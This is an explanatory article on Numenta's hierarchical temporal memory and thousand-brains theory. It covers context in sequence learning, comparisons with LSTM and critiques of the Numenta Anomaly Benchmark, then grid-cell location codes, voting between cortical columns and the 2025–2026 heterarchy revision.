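Hawkins and Ahmad illustrate the role of context with two sequences, ABCD and XBCY. Each letter stands for an input that activates its own 40 mini-columns. The network should predict D after ABC and Y after XBC. Both end in BC, so the network needs some record of how the sequence began.

Suppose the network is first trained on the sequence ABCD. Nothing predicts A, so all 32 cells in each of its 40 mini-columns fire, 1,280 cells in total. B's mini-columns also burst, and the algorithm chooses one cell in each to connect to the cells chosen for A. Call these 40 cells B′. In the same way, the algorithm connects a set of cells for C, called C′, to B′, and cells for D to C′. After enough repeats, A puts the B′ cells into the predictive state. When B arrives, only those 40 cells fire, and they put the C′ cells into the predictive state.

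XBCY takes longer to learn because it shares B and C with ABCD. When XBCY first appears, X predicts nothing, so B bursts. The algorithm chooses a different set of cells, B″, to connect to X, since the segments on the B′ cells respond to A. But the burst also activates the B′ cells, which predict C′. The network therefore represents C as part of ABCD and predicts D instead of Y. Once X reliably predicts B″, only the B″ cells fire when B arrives. Nothing then predicts C, so it bursts, and the algorithm chooses new cells, C″, to follow B″. With more repeats, C″ comes to predict Y.

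After training, B and C still activate the same mini-columns in both sequences, but different cells fire within them:

| Sequence | Cells that fire for B | Cells that fire for C | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | B′ | C′ | D |
| XBCY | B″ | C″ | Y |

If the algorithm picks one cell at random from the 32 in each of 40 mini-columns, two such sets will share only one or two cells on average, far below the threshold of 15. A segment that detects C′ will therefore not respond to C″. If the network receives B with no context, the mini-columns burst and the network predicts both C′ and C″. When C follows, both sets fire, and the network predicts both D and Y until the next input determines which is correct.

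In this scheme, context spreads along a sequence one step at a time, and each step needs several repeats. *A Two-Layer Self-Organizing Map with Vector Symbolic Architecture for Spatiotemporal Sequence Learning* makes the related criticism that HTM adapts slowly to fast-changing data because it has to create and strengthen so many connections.

In principle, 40 mini-columns of 32 cells can represent the same input in 32⁴⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) different contexts, but a network can store far fewer transitions. A network of 2,048 such mini-columns has 65,536 cells. If each cell can recognise 200 patterns and each transition uses one pattern on each of 40 cells, the network can store roughly 320,000 transitions.

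Hawkins and Ahmad also tested a network with only one cell per mini-column. The input stream mixed random elements with sequences such as XABCDE and YABCFG, and the best possible accuracy was 50%. The full network reached 50%, while the single-cell version reached only about 33%.

### What is biological and what is simplified?

The biological evidence is strongest for the neuron model. Experiments support NMDA spikes, their threshold of 8 to 20 synapses, and sparse activity in several sensory areas. Researchers have also found that cortical activity becomes sparser when an animal receives a predictable stream of sensations. The theory explains this because an expected input fires one cell per mini-column instead of all of them. Other explanations are possible, so a better test is the theory's more specific prediction that a surprising input activates the cells of a mini-column together. There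 is less evidence for the learning rule. Hawkins and Ahmad cite an experiment in which changes were confined to individual dendrite segments, but note that the effect was not yet widely established.

The software greatly simplifies the biology. Cells are either on or off, time advances in equal steps, and the spatial pooler selects mini-columns by ranking their scores. All the cells in a mini-column share one proximal segment, which Numenta acknowledges has no counterpart in biology. The software can also add a synapse in a single step, while an adult brain may take hours to grow one.

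Hawkins and Ahmad leave one problem in the circuit unsolved. The cells of a mini-column have to become active together while they learn their shared input, but a predicted cell has to silence the others. They expect that some mechanism switches between these two behaviors, but they don't propose one. They also say that the cells need not be grouped into anatomical mini-columns, as long as the cells in each group share an input and can inhibit one another. New anatomical findings are therefore easier to reconcile with the theory, which also makes it harder to refute on anatomical grounds.

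### Why was there no working hierarchy?

Numenta's 2011 document describes regions stacked in levels, with each level learning larger patterns than the one below. But it lists attention, timing, behaviour and feedback between regions as parts of the theory that the company had not yet built. The algorithms covered a single layer of cells, roughly equivalent to layer 3 of one region. The later experiments in *Continuous online sequence learning with an unsupervised neural network model* (Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins, 2015) also used one region and left out feedback.

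A hierarchy needs lower levels to send up something that changes more slowly than their input, like the names of sequences in On Intelligence. The 2011 design was meant to do this by predicting several steps ahead. If a region has just received note B and predicts C, D, E and F, its output covers all five notes. When C arrives, the region adds G and drops B, so only a fifth of the output changes. In the 2015 version, basal dendrites predict only the next input. The active cells change at every step, so the network has no stable signal to pass up.

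Users noticed the mismatch with the name. In the Numenta forum thread *H is for Hierarchy, but where is it?*, Matt told them that the software could link regions together, but that getting the regions to learn a useful hierarchy was "still very much a research topic". Nobody had settled what each layer should represent or what one level should send to the next. He said that Numenta's first-generation algorithms had a hierarchy, but that the company had since spent several years making a single node of it biologically realistic.

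## How well did hierarchical temporal memory do against other methods?

HTM did well in Numenta's own tests, which used artificial sequences and streams of single numbers. Outsiders who repeated some of that work found that simpler methods did about as well or better, and that HTM's memory for long sequences did not improve its results on real data.

### Artificial sequences

Cui and colleagues compared HTM mainly with long short-term memory (LSTM), then the leading neural network for sequences. An LSTM carries information from step to step and learns when to store, use or drop it.

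The first test used eight sequences like ABCD and XBCY, in which the last symbol depends on how the sequence began. The researchers played them in random order, with a random symbol after each one, and measured how often each method predicted the last symbol. HTM reached perfect accuracy while processing each symbol only once. An LSTM retrained every 1,000 symbols on the previous 9,000 also reached perfect accuracy, but more slowly.

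After 10,000 symbols, the researchers swapped the endings of pairs of sequences. HTM soon recovered. The retrained LSTM took much longer because its stored data still contained the old endings. Another LSTM, which adjusted its weights after every symbol, also recovered quickly, although its predictions had never become perfect. So part of HTM's advantage came from how the researchers trained the first LSTM.

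HTM also did better when a sequence had four possible endings, and it lost no accuracy when the researchers deleted up to 30% of its cells. The LSTM's performance declined rapidly with much less damage, but it had only 20 memory cells, while HTM had 65,536.

HTM had more trouble with noise inside a sequence. When a random symbol replaced one near the beginning, HTM's accuracy fell to about 50%, which is what a system would score if it remembered only the previous symbol. An LSTM trained with such noise from the start did slightly better. LSTM also learned a small artificial grammar perfectly, while HTM reached 98.4% accuracy.

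### New York taxi demand

Cui and colleagues tested the methods on real data by predicting the number of New York taxi passengers per half hour, two and a half hours ahead. HTM and LSTM did about equally well, and both clearly beat two other kinds of neural network and ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method. In *Hierarchical Temporal Memory and Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Prediction*, Struye and Latré (2020) give HTM's average error as 8.1% of mean demand and LSTM's as 8.2%. Simply repeating the count from the same time the previous day gives an error of 17.8%.

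Cui and colleagues then altered the data from 1 April onwards, cutting weekday morning demand by 20% and raising weekday night demand by 20%. Both methods' errors jumped. HTM's fell back in about two weeks, while LSTM's stayed high for much longer. But the LSTM networks learned only once a week, from the last 1,000, 3,000 or 6,000 readings. Six thousand half-hourly readings cover almost 18 weeks, so data from before the change made up most of the largest training set for two months afterwards.

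### What happened when outsiders repeated the test?

Struye and Latré, at the University of Antwerp, reran the taxi forecasts and found errors in how both methods had been handled. HTM's classifier had learned from readings that should not yet have been available to it, though fixing this made little difference. The LSTM was at a bigger disadvantage because it started forecasting with an empty memory after each weekly retraining, which made its predictions erratic for a while. They also note that HTM's spatial pooler had gone through the first 5,000 readings five times before forecasting began, which doesn't fit Numenta's description of HTM as learning in a single pass.

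They corrected these errors, except for the extra passes, and tuned the LSTM. Converted to percentages of mean demand, their results were:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Same time on the previous day | 17.8% |
| HTM | 8.2% |
| HTM without temporal memory | 7.4% |
| LSTM after basic corrections | 6.4% |
| LSTM that receives a block of recent readings at once | 5.4% |
| Simple network with no memory, given the same block | 5.4% |

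The best LSTM's error was 27% below the best HTM's. (Struye and Latré reported 32%, measuring from an earlier point in the data.) The most accurate LSTM took longer to run than HTM, but a smaller one was nearly as accurate and took 50 seconds, compared with 72 for the fastest accurate version of HTM.

HTM forecast taxi passenger counts better with its temporal memory switched off, leaving it only the current count, the time and the day of the week as input. But the best LSTM didn't use its memory either, and a simple network did just as well with the same input. The taxi data are therefore a poor test of sequence memory, and HTM's good result on them is not evidence that its sequence memory is useful.

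Struye and Latré go too far when they conclude that HTM can't find a daily pattern unless it receives the time of day. Its error quadrupled when they removed the time and date, but they tested the version without temporal memory, which then received only the current count. Any method would fail with so little information, and the LSTM still had the last 75 readings. The test therefore doesn't show what the full HTM system could do.

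Struye and Latré also tested both methods on hourly counts of Reddit comments from 2007 to 2015, when the average rose from a few hundred to more than 50,000. HTM's error was 54% of the error from repeating the previous day's count, and it adapted to the growth with almost no adjustment, as Numenta had said it would. The LSTM's error was 95% on the same measure, because the researchers had scaled its input using only the first 5,000 hours, about seven months of data. After they made a routine change, rescaling the data in successive windows, its error fell to 31%. They found no forecasting task for which they would choose HTM.

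### How HTM detects anomalies

Numenta put HTM to practical use mainly in anomaly detection, which means spotting unusual behaviour in a stream of data. Ahmad and Purdy (2016), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection for Streaming Analytics*, explain the method. At each step, the software calculates a raw anomaly score:

*s* = 1 − (active mini-columns that HTM predicted) / (all active mini-columns)

If HTM predicted 30 of the 40 active mini-columns, the score is 0.25. HTM can predict several inputs at once, so the score is zero if any one of them arrives.

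Raw scores would cause many false alarms in a noisy stream, where surprises are common. The software therefore calculates an anomaly likelihood, which compares recent scores with the stream's usual ones:

*L* = 1 − *Q*[(*m* − μ) / σ]

Here *m* is the average of the last 10 raw scores, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the last 8,000. *Q*(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies more than *z* standard deviations above its mean. The software raises an alarm when *L* reaches 0.99999, which requires *m* to be about 4.3 standard deviations above μ.

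If a stream's raw scores have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, one completely unpredicted reading, with a score of 1, raises the ten-reading average to only 0.28. Six of the ten readings must be completely unpredicted to trigger an alarm. In a stream that HTM predicts almost perfectly, with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.02, one such reading triggers an alarm.

Numenta used the method in a live product that monitored shares and social media. A single five-minute spike in the trading volume of Facebook shares was normal, but two in a row set off an alarm. Each reading took less than 10 milliseconds to process. Ahmad and Purdy point out that the likelihood calculation would work with any method that produces an anomaly score, not just HTM.

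### The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark

*Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (Lavin and Ahmad, 2015) introduced the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark (NAB), a public test for real-time anomaly detectors. It has 58 files with about 365,000 readings in total. Most are real data, such as server load, the temperature of an industrial machine and the volume of Twitter posts. People labelled the anomalies, following written rules.

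NAB puts a window around each labelled anomaly. The windows in a file together cover 10% of its length, and the first 15% of the file is a learning period that doesn't count towards the score. The earliest alarm in a window earns credit, and further alarms in that window count for nothing. With equal weights for hits and false alarms, an alarm at position *y* scores:

2 / (1 + *e*^(5*y*)) − 1

The position *y* is negative inside the window, zero at its end and positive afterwards, so an alarm at the start of the window earns nearly 1 point and one at the end earns nothing. A detector loses little for a false alarm soon after the window, but nearly a full point for a much later one. It also loses points for missing a window. NAB adds up the results and rescales them so that a detector that never raises an alarm gets 0 and a perfect one gets 100. It also has alternative weightings for users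 who particularly want to avoid false alarms or missed anomalies.

In the first results, HTM scored 64.7, ahead of Twitter's detector at 47.1 and Skyline, from the online marketplace Etsy, at 35.7. Only HTM caught a subtle change in the machine's temperature that preceded a catastrophic failure. HTM's score later rose to 70.1 in Numenta's 2017 paper, according to htm-community's *The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark*, a version of the test that volunteers maintain. A copy of the scoreboard on Ecosyste.ms adds ARTime, a newer detector that has overtaken HTM:

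| Detector | Standard score |
|---|---|
| ARTime | 74.9 |
| Numenta's HTM | 69.7–70.5 |
| CAD OSE | 69.9 |
| KNN CAD | 58.0 |
| Numenta's HTM, raw score only | 53.6 |
| Simple threshold | 50.8 |
| Twitter | 47.1 |
| Etsy Skyline | 35.7 |
| Random alarms | 11.0 |

Numenta had an advantage because it designed the test. In Domino's *Numenta Anomaly Benchmark*, Numenta says that NAB helped it test and improve its own algorithm. NAB also sets each detector's alarm threshold to give the best score on the full set of files. This helps every detector and explains why even random alarms score above zero, but the scores therefore don't measure performance on new data.

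It is also unclear how much of the score comes from HTM's predictions. Without the likelihood calculation, which added about 16 points, HTM scored only 2.8 points more than a simple threshold check that Numenta's detector also includes. The likelihood calculation might do worse with a simpler predictor, but nobody can credit HTM with the whole lead until someone tests that.

fxai's *Attempting the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark* (2016) describes a more direct test of HTM's memory. The blogger behind it rebuilt the detector with one cell per mini-column instead of 32, so that it could remember only which input follows which. It scored 64.6, against 65.3 for Numenta's version at the time. The rebuilt detector also differed in other ways, including how it calculated anomaly scores, so this comparison alone can't isolate the effect of memory. But going back to 32 cells in the same software lowered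 the score by 2.6 points on fxai's own version of the scoring.

Those extra cells let HTM tell ABCD from XBCY. The taxi and NAB results suggest that this ability helped little on the kind of data Numenta chose for its demonstrations. fxai's explanation is that regular sampling spreads one real event over many readings, so the steps from one reading to the next don't form a meaningful sequence.

### Is the benchmark sound?

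Singh and Olinsky criticised the scoring in 2017. According to *Precision and Recall for Time Series* (2018), they objected that the window size has to be fixed in advance, that parts of the scoring function are ambiguous, that it relies on unexplained constants and that scores have no lower limit. Lavin and Ahmad had already answered part of this when they tried windows covering 5% to 20% of a file and found that the scores hardly changed.

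According to *Anomaly Detection in Predictive Maintenance* (2021), Singh and Olinsky also found that NAB rewards detectors too much for avoiding false alarms and lets them miss many anomalies. fxai complained of the opposite, that the standard weights are too lenient on false alarms, and estimated that one correct detection makes up for about 20 of them. The choice of weights affects the ranking. With heavier penalties for false alarms, CAD OSE comes first with 67.0, ahead of ARTime with 65.1 and HTM with about 62.

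The data may be a bigger problem than the scoring. Wu and Keogh's *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) examined popular collections from Numenta, Yahoo, NASA and others. It concluded that most of the individual series had at least one of four flaws, and that much of the field's apparent progress might be an illusion. One flaw is that some anomalies are trivial to find. On Yahoo's data, a single line of code matched much of what a complex method had achieved. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) describes similar faults in commonly used data sets, including wrong labels, unrealistically frequent anomalies and anomalies that cluster at the end of a series, where a detector can find them by guessing.

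A member of Numenta's forum shared Wu and Keogh's paper in the thread *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* and called it "certainly alarming". The one-line test isn't decisive, because a line of code written after seeing the anomalies may not work on new data. But this weakness doesn't affect the complaint about wrong labels.

Researchers have since moved to other tests. *PaAno* (2026) evaluates a new detector on TSB-AD, a 2024 collection with corrected labels, and omits a common scoring adjustment that inflates results. We can't infer HTM's rank on TSB-AD from its second place on NAB, so its standing against current detectors is unknown.

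### Images, language and products

HTM had shown much less success outside streams of numbers. Cui and colleagues tested it only on symbols and single values, and left open whether it could handle speech or video. Raw speech and video rarely repeat exactly, so their sequences are hard for HTM to learn. Cui and colleagues suggested that another method, such as a deep network, might have to extract features first. Struye and Latré knew of no general encoder for sound.

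For language, Numenta licensed its technology to Cortical.io, which encodes words as SDRs, HTM's way of representing meaning. This did not make temporal memory a competitive language model.

Numenta's first commercial product, Grok, looked for anomalies in computer systems and later passed to a separate company, Grokstream. Grokstream's *A Machine Learning Guide to HTM* still promotes the approach, although it wrongly describes HTM as derived from the thousand-brains theory, which came years later. Numenta itself did not keep building its business on HTM, and its 2023 product runs transformers instead.

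### Why did the field pass HTM by?

Cui and colleagues offer one possible reason. Most forecasting benchmarks train a system on one set of data and test it on another with similar statistics, so a system gains nothing by learning continuously. That criticism is fair, but it can't fully explain HTM's reception, because HTM lost to an LSTM with properly scaled input even on the Reddit data, which changed greatly over time.

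A shortage of evidence also held HTM back. Struye and Latré could find only one published comparison of HTM and LSTM for forecasting, and it came from Numenta. fxai found the lack of standard test problems the most frustrating part of working on HTM. Other researchers had little reason to learn an unfamiliar system without independent results in its favour, and the results that appeared gave them even less reason to do so.

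HTM's design explains more of its failure on images and language. Without backpropagation or a working hierarchy, it had no good way to learn features from raw data and depended on encoders designed by hand. This mattered less for a stream of temperatures, where a simple encoder is enough, but HTM had to compete there with methods that already worked well and needed little computation.

Neglect of the software probably began too late to be the main cause. Volunteers made their own version of NAB partly because development of the original had slowed and Numenta had not updated it for Python 3. When ARTime took first place, the forum post *ARTime leading the Numenta anomally benchmark* thanked Numenta's staff for adding the result so quickly while they were "focused on other things".

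## How does the thousand-brains theory say a cortical column learns an object?

HTM learned sequences that arrive from outside, but much of what the brain senses changes because the body moves. *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning the Structure of the World* (Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui, 2017) extended HTM to cover these changes. It starts from the observation that a person moving a finger over a familiar coffee cup expects a particular sensation at the next point. To predict that sensation, the brain needs to know where on the cup the finger will be.

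If the brain stores each feature together with its location on the object, it can predict the result of a movement it has never made before. For ten points on a cup, it needs only ten such pairs. Memorising past movements and sensations in order would not be enough, because a finger can visit those ten points in more than 3.6 million different orders.

The location has to be relative to the cup rather than the body, because the cup may be anywhere on the table. Each finger also needs its own location, since each touches a different part of the cup. Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui concluded that every column that handles touch has a location signal for its own patch of skin. They argued that columns that handle vision also have location signals for their patches of the retina.

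The researchers had deduced this location signal but not observed it. The first step is hard to dispute, because predicting the result of a new movement requires some information about location. The last step is weaker, because the brain could calculate the hand's position on the cup in one place and send the result to each column. The researchers expected part of the calculation to depend on connections with other regions.

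### Grid cells and path integration

In 2017 Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui could not say how a column would calculate a location, but they knew that neurons called grid cells solve a similar problem. Grid cells, which neuroscientists first reported in 2005, are in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. As a rat walks around a room, a single grid cell fires at many places, which form a regular pattern of triangles across the floor.

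Grid cells belong to groups called modules. The cells in a module have firing patterns with the same spacing and orientation, but each pattern is shifted a little from the others. Together the patterns cover the whole floor, so some cells in the module are active wherever the rat goes. If a researcher arranges the cells on a diamond-shaped tile according to where they fire, the active cells form a small bump. The bump moves across the tile as the rat walks, and when it leaves one edge it re-enters at the opposite edge.

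The bump keeps moving correctly in the dark, so the cells must be using information about the rat's own movements. This is path integration, which means keeping track of a location by adding up movements. Whichever route the rat takes to a place, the same grid cells are active when it arrives. Lewis, Purdy and colleagues (2019), in *Locations in the Neocortex*, express the process as:

φ(new) = [φ(old) + *M* × *d*] mod 1

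Here φ is the bump's position on the tile, measured from 0 to 1 in each of two directions, and *d* is the movement. The matrix *M* scales and rotates the movement to fit the module's spacing and orientation. "Mod 1" means keeping only the part after the decimal point, so a bump that moves off one edge of the tile comes back in at the opposite edge.

In a module with a spacing of 4 cm, a movement of 3 cm along one axis of the pattern shifts the bump by 0.75. If the bump started at 0.5, it would reach 1.25, which wraps around to 0.25. In a module with a spacing of 5 cm, the same movement would shift it by 0.6, from 0.5 to 0.1. Small errors build up over many movements, so the brain uses familiar landmarks to correct the position.

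Hawkins thinks the neocortex inherited this system. In a second interview with Lex Fridman, in 2021, he suggested that evolution repackaged an old circuit for mapping places into the cortical column, made it general enough to map anything, and copied it many times. That could explain how the human brain grew so quickly, though he presented it as a theory.

### A unique code for each location on each object

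A single module can't identify a location, because its pattern repeats. But the patterns of modules with different spacings or orientations repeat at different places, so the combination of their positions rarely recurs. Lewis and colleagues give the example of 10 modules that can each distinguish 25 positions. Together they have 25¹⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁴.

The combination of module positions can also show which object the sensor is on. When an animal enters a new room, the modules appear to start from a new set of positions. Lewis and colleagues propose that a column does the same with a new object, starting each module at a random position. Movement then determines the codes for every other location on that object, including those the sensor hasn't reached yet.

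A version in one dimension shows how this works. Three modules have patterns that repeat every 3, 4 and 5 cm, so the full combination repeats only every 60 cm. The starting positions below, for the base of a cup and the tip of a pen, are chosen at random:

| Location | 3 cm module | 4 cm module | 5 cm module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base of cup | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 cm up the cup | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Tip of pen | 0 | 3 | 1 |
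| 2 cm along the pen | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The second and third rows match in two modules and differ only in the 3 cm module. With only 60 combinations, the codes for different objects would soon overlap, but overlap is very unlikely when there are 10¹⁴.

A column that has learned path integration can use it on any object, including new ones, because a 2 cm movement shifts each module by the same amount on the cup as on the pen.

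### The circuit

In the theory, layer 6 of a column represents the sensor's location on the object, using modules like those in the entorhinal cortex. Layer 4 combines this location with the input from the sensor. Layer 3 represents the whole object with a code that stays the same as the sensor moves. The researchers chose layer 6 for the location partly because about 45% of the synapses on layer 4 cells come from layer 6.

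Layer 4 works much like HTM's temporal memory, except that the context is a location instead of the previous input. All the cells in a mini-column respond to the same feature, but each can learn to fire for that feature at different locations. For each movement, the column goes through these steps:

1. A copy of the movement command reaches layer 6, which shifts its location code.
2. The new location puts some layer 4 cells into the predictive state. These are the cells for features the column has learned at that location.
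3. The sensation arrives at layer 4. Any predicted cells that match it fire. If no prediction matches, the feature's mini-columns burst.
4. The active cells in layer 4 activate the matching locations in layer 6 and the matching objects in layer 3.

To learn a new object, the column sets its modules to a random starting state and activates a small set of layer 3 cells, which stay active while the finger explores. At each point, Hebbian learning connects the location to the feature and the feature to the object. The column ends up storing the object as a list of features at locations, which Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui compare to the way design software stores a shape.

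The layer 3 code is the kind of stable signal that HTM's sequence memory lacked. But forming it required the researchers to reset layer 3 whenever they switched to a new object during training. They suggest that a long enough pause in sensation could cause the same reset in the brain.

Each paper simulated only part of the circuit. The 2017 network had layers 4 and 3 and received locations as input. The 2019 network calculated locations with layers 6 and 4 but had no layer 3.

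### Following one finger over a cup

Suppose a column has learned a cup, a glass and a bowl, all standing upright and seen from the side. All three have a lip on the left and on the right. Three centimetres below the lip, the glass is smooth on both sides, while the cup is smooth on the left but has a handle on the right. The bowl is so shallow that the edge of its base is 3 cm below its lip. The cup and the glass are both 8 cm wide.

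The finger first touches a lip. The column has no location yet, so it activates all six places where it has felt a lip before. The finger then moves down 3 cm, and layer 6 shifts all six candidates by that amount. Layer 4 now predicts a smooth wall, a handle or the edge of a base, depending on the candidate. Each new touch removes the candidates that predicted something else:

| Touch | Sensation | Remaining candidates |
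|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lip | Left or right lip of the cup, glass or bowl |
| 2, after moving down 3 cm | Smooth wall | Left wall of the cup; left or right wall of the glass |
| 3, after moving 8 cm to the right | Handle | Handle of the cup |
| 4, after moving up 3 cm | Lip | Right lip of the cup |

Before the third touch, the candidate on the right wall of the glass moves into empty space, where the column has learned nothing. The candidate on the left wall predicts another smooth wall, so feeling the handle rules it out. The fourth sensation is the same as the first, but it's no longer ambiguous because the column has tracked the finger's location on the cup.

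Robots use a similar strategy to find their position on a map, so the procedure itself is sound, but it is less certain that neurons can carry it out. Layer 6 has to keep several possible locations active and move them all together. In a leading model of grid cells, however, several bumps of activity collapse into one. Lewis and colleagues leave this problem open, though they suggest that neurons might instead switch rapidly between the possible locations, representing one at a time.

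### What the simulations found

Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui gave each simulated column 2,400 cells in layer 4 and 4,096 in layer 3. Each object had 10 features at different locations, and the objects shared many features. In one example, a single column needed 11 touches to identify an object, while three connected columns needed four. With enough columns, one touch was sufficient.

The researchers also compared a single column with an ideal observer, a program that stores every feature and location perfectly, and the column did almost as well. Without locations, the program needed many more touches and couldn't tell some objects apart.

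A single column recognised up to 400 objects without error, but this test used easier objects. Their features came from a library of 5,000, so a feature on one object would appear, on average, less than once among all the others. Adding columns made recognition faster but barely increased the number of objects the network could learn. After 30 touches, noise that changed 20% of the active bits for the sensation, or 40% of those for the location, did not affect the network's accuracy.

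The task was easier than it would be for a brain because the network received its sensor's location on the object as an input, before it had identified the object. A person who touches something in the dark doesn't have that information.

Lewis and colleagues gave their network only features and movements, so it had to infer the object and the location together. Each object had 10 features on a four-by-four grid. The network learned an object by visiting every point once, and was then tested on the points in a different order.

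With 100 objects and only 10 kinds of feature, three or four touches were usually enough. A rough calculation shows why. The objects have 1,000 points in total, so each feature occurs at about 100 of them. After the next movement, a wrong candidate remains only if it lands on one of the object's 10 points and the feature there matches, which has a chance of at most about 10/16 × 1/10, or 1 in 16. The second touch therefore leaves about six wrong candidates, and the third leaves fewer than one on average.

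The network could do this only if its 10 modules were large enough:

| Cells in each module | Result with 100 objects |
|---|---|
| 729 (27 × 27) | Often failed to recognise an object, even after many touches |
| 900 (30 × 30) | Recognised every object, but took longer than an ideal observer |
| 1,600 (40 × 40) | Almost matched an ideal observer |

Repeated features, rather than the number of location codes, limited the network. Touching a feature that occurs in many places activates so many cells in layer 6 that the codes for other locations seem to be active too. HTM has the same problem when it stores too many patterns in one SDR.

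Capacity grew in proportion to the number of cells in each module and the number of different features. Adding modules helped less and less, because layer 4 accepted a location if 80% of its code was active. The network could reliably recognise an object that had at least one fairly uncommon feature. With 10 modules of 100 cells, "uncommon" meant that the network had learned the feature in about 10 places or fewer.

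These simulations show that the circuit can search for an object efficiently, but they don't show that it can recognise real objects. Lewis and colleagues used flat, random patterns and gave the network their features directly, so it didn't have to extract them from raw images or touch.

The objects also stayed in the orientation the network had learned them in. If a cup is on its side, a finger that moves straight up moves across the cup instead of along it, so the column needs the cup's orientation to shift its location code correctly. The researchers suggested that the neocortex has something like head-direction cells, which fire when an animal faces a particular way, but neither simulation included such cells.

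### Voting between columns

A single column is slow to recognise an object because it senses only one small part at a time. Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui compare this to looking at the world through a straw. A person who grasps a cup with five fingers can often recognise it without moving them, which the theory attributes to voting among columns.

The votes travel along connections between the layer 3 cells of different columns. If one finger's column has narrowed the object down to a cup or a glass, and another's to a cup or a bowl, the "cup" cells in the two columns support each other. With this support, they silence the other cells in their own columns, and both columns settle on the cup. Voting speeds up recognition, but learning a new object still requires movement.

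According to the theory, vision works the same way. Columns that receive input from different patches of the retina each sense part of the cup, and by voting they can recognise it in a single glance. Columns for sight and touch can also vote with each other, because they exchange only the object's identity, not what they sense or where.

In *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells in the Neocortex* (2019), Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues used this idea to explain how the brain combines the senses. They argue that the neocortex has hundreds or thousands of separate models of a cup, each based on different input, rather than a single model that includes both its look and its feel, and that voting brings these models into agreement. The thousand-brains theory is named after these many models.

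Hawkins told Fridman that people are conscious only of the result of the vote. Each eye movement changes the input to the columns, but a person looking at a water bottle sees one steady bottle. This steady perception is consistent with a stable code in layer 3, but it doesn't show that voting produces conscious perception, and neither simulation tested this.

In the 2017 simulation, each column received its location on the object, so the columns could recognise an object in one touch. Without that information, columns that share only the object's identity when they vote can't check whether the fingers are in the right positions relative to one another. If five fingers felt the parts of a cup in the wrong arrangement, their columns could still identify the object as a cup.

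Voting also gets harder when the hand touches two objects at once. Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui suspect that if the index and ring fingers are on one object while the thumb and middle finger are on another, the columns would settle on one of the two.

The reach of the connections also limits what columns can recognise by voting. Columns in V1 could recognise a small printed letter this way, but the parts of a large letter would be too far apart for the connections to span, so a higher region would have to recognise it. The theory therefore still needs a hierarchy, although each level can recognise whole objects. The early papers dealt mainly with single columns and voting, and in 2025 Hawkins and colleagues returned to the other connections between regions.

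### Can the same circuit explain thinking?

Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues extend the theory from objects such as cups to language, mathematics and other abstract knowledge. Their argument depends on Mountcastle's proposal that all cortical columns work in the same way. If he is right, and columns for touch store what they learn at locations, then columns for language must also use locations. If the neocortex is less uniform than Mountcastle thought, the argument fails, even if the theory is right about touch.

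In this extension, thinking is movement through a reference frame. A column's input can come from other parts of the neocortex that have already recognised a word or an equation, and a "movement" can be anything that leads from one idea to another, such as a verb or a mathematical operation. Someone solving an equation starts at one location, applies an operation and arrives at another. If they fail, they may have chosen the wrong operation and need a different route.

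A timeline is a simple example of a reference frame for ideas. Someone who arranges historical events by date can move forwards or backwards from one to the next. If they put the same events on a map, different events are close together, and other connections are easier to see.

In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins hypothesizes that the brain arranges all knowledge in reference frames, and allows that some concepts may need more than three dimensions. A blogger's review, *Thoughts on Hawkins’ “A Thousand Brains”* (2024), calls this a big caveat. The theory gives no method for finding how many dimensions a concept needs. The framework paper says only that a column must discover the right number itself, along with what counts as a movement and how each movement changes the location.

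The mathematics of grid cells doesn't carry over easily to ideas either. In the formula for path integration, movements add together, so their order makes no difference. Going 3 cm up and then 2 cm to the right leads to the same place as going right first. For many operations on ideas, order matters. Starting from 5, doubling and then adding 3 gives 13, but adding 3 and then doubling gives 16. Doubling also changes a large number more than a small one, while a given movement shifts a grid module by the same amount wherever it starts. A column that reasoned about arithmetic would need another rule for updating its location, and the framework paper doesn't provide one.

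Some evidence supports the idea. People find a list easier to remember when they imagine its items at places along a familiar route, and brain scans have found grid-like signals in the neocortex during some cognitive tasks. But Numenta had working simulations only for recognising simple patterns. Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues offered no simulation of language or reasoning, and acknowledged that they were still far from working out the details.

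## How does the 2025–2026 revision explain hierarchy and the thalamus?

In the 2017 and 2019 simulations, a column could recognise an object only in the orientation it had learned. The theory also explained little about the signals that regions of the neocortex send one another, apart from votes. Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay addressed both problems in *Hierarchy or Heterarchy?*, which they posted in July 2025 and revised in August 2026 as "The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0".

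The original theory left out the connections that run up and down between regions, and those that run from a column back to the thalamus. The thalamus receives far more connections from the neocortex than from the nerve fibres whose signals it relays.

### Parallel and hierarchical at once

Some of the anatomy fits the standard account of vision, in which only regions near the top of the hierarchy recognise whole objects. Cells in layer 3 of one region send signals to layer 4 of the next, and no such connection runs the other way. But V2, the region after V1, also receives some visual input directly through the thalamus. As far as anatomists know, every column also has layer 5 cells that send signals to movement centres outside the neocortex, so information can affect behaviour without reaching the top of the hierarchy.

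Hawkins and colleagues call this arrangement a heterarchy, in which two regions can work in parallel and as levels of a hierarchy at the same time. Each region recognises complete objects from its own input. The connections between regions record that one object is part of another. When someone looks at a dog, for example, the higher region might represent the dog while the lower one represents its head. A moment later the higher region might represent the head and the lower one an eye.

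By shifting attention in this way, two regions could learn objects with any number of levels. Clay explained in the forum thread *2025/07* (2025) that two regions is the minimum, and that the human brain clearly has more. She said that many mammals have only two or three levels, and that people never seem to attend to more than one whole and one of its parts at once. More levels may be necessary for abstract ideas.

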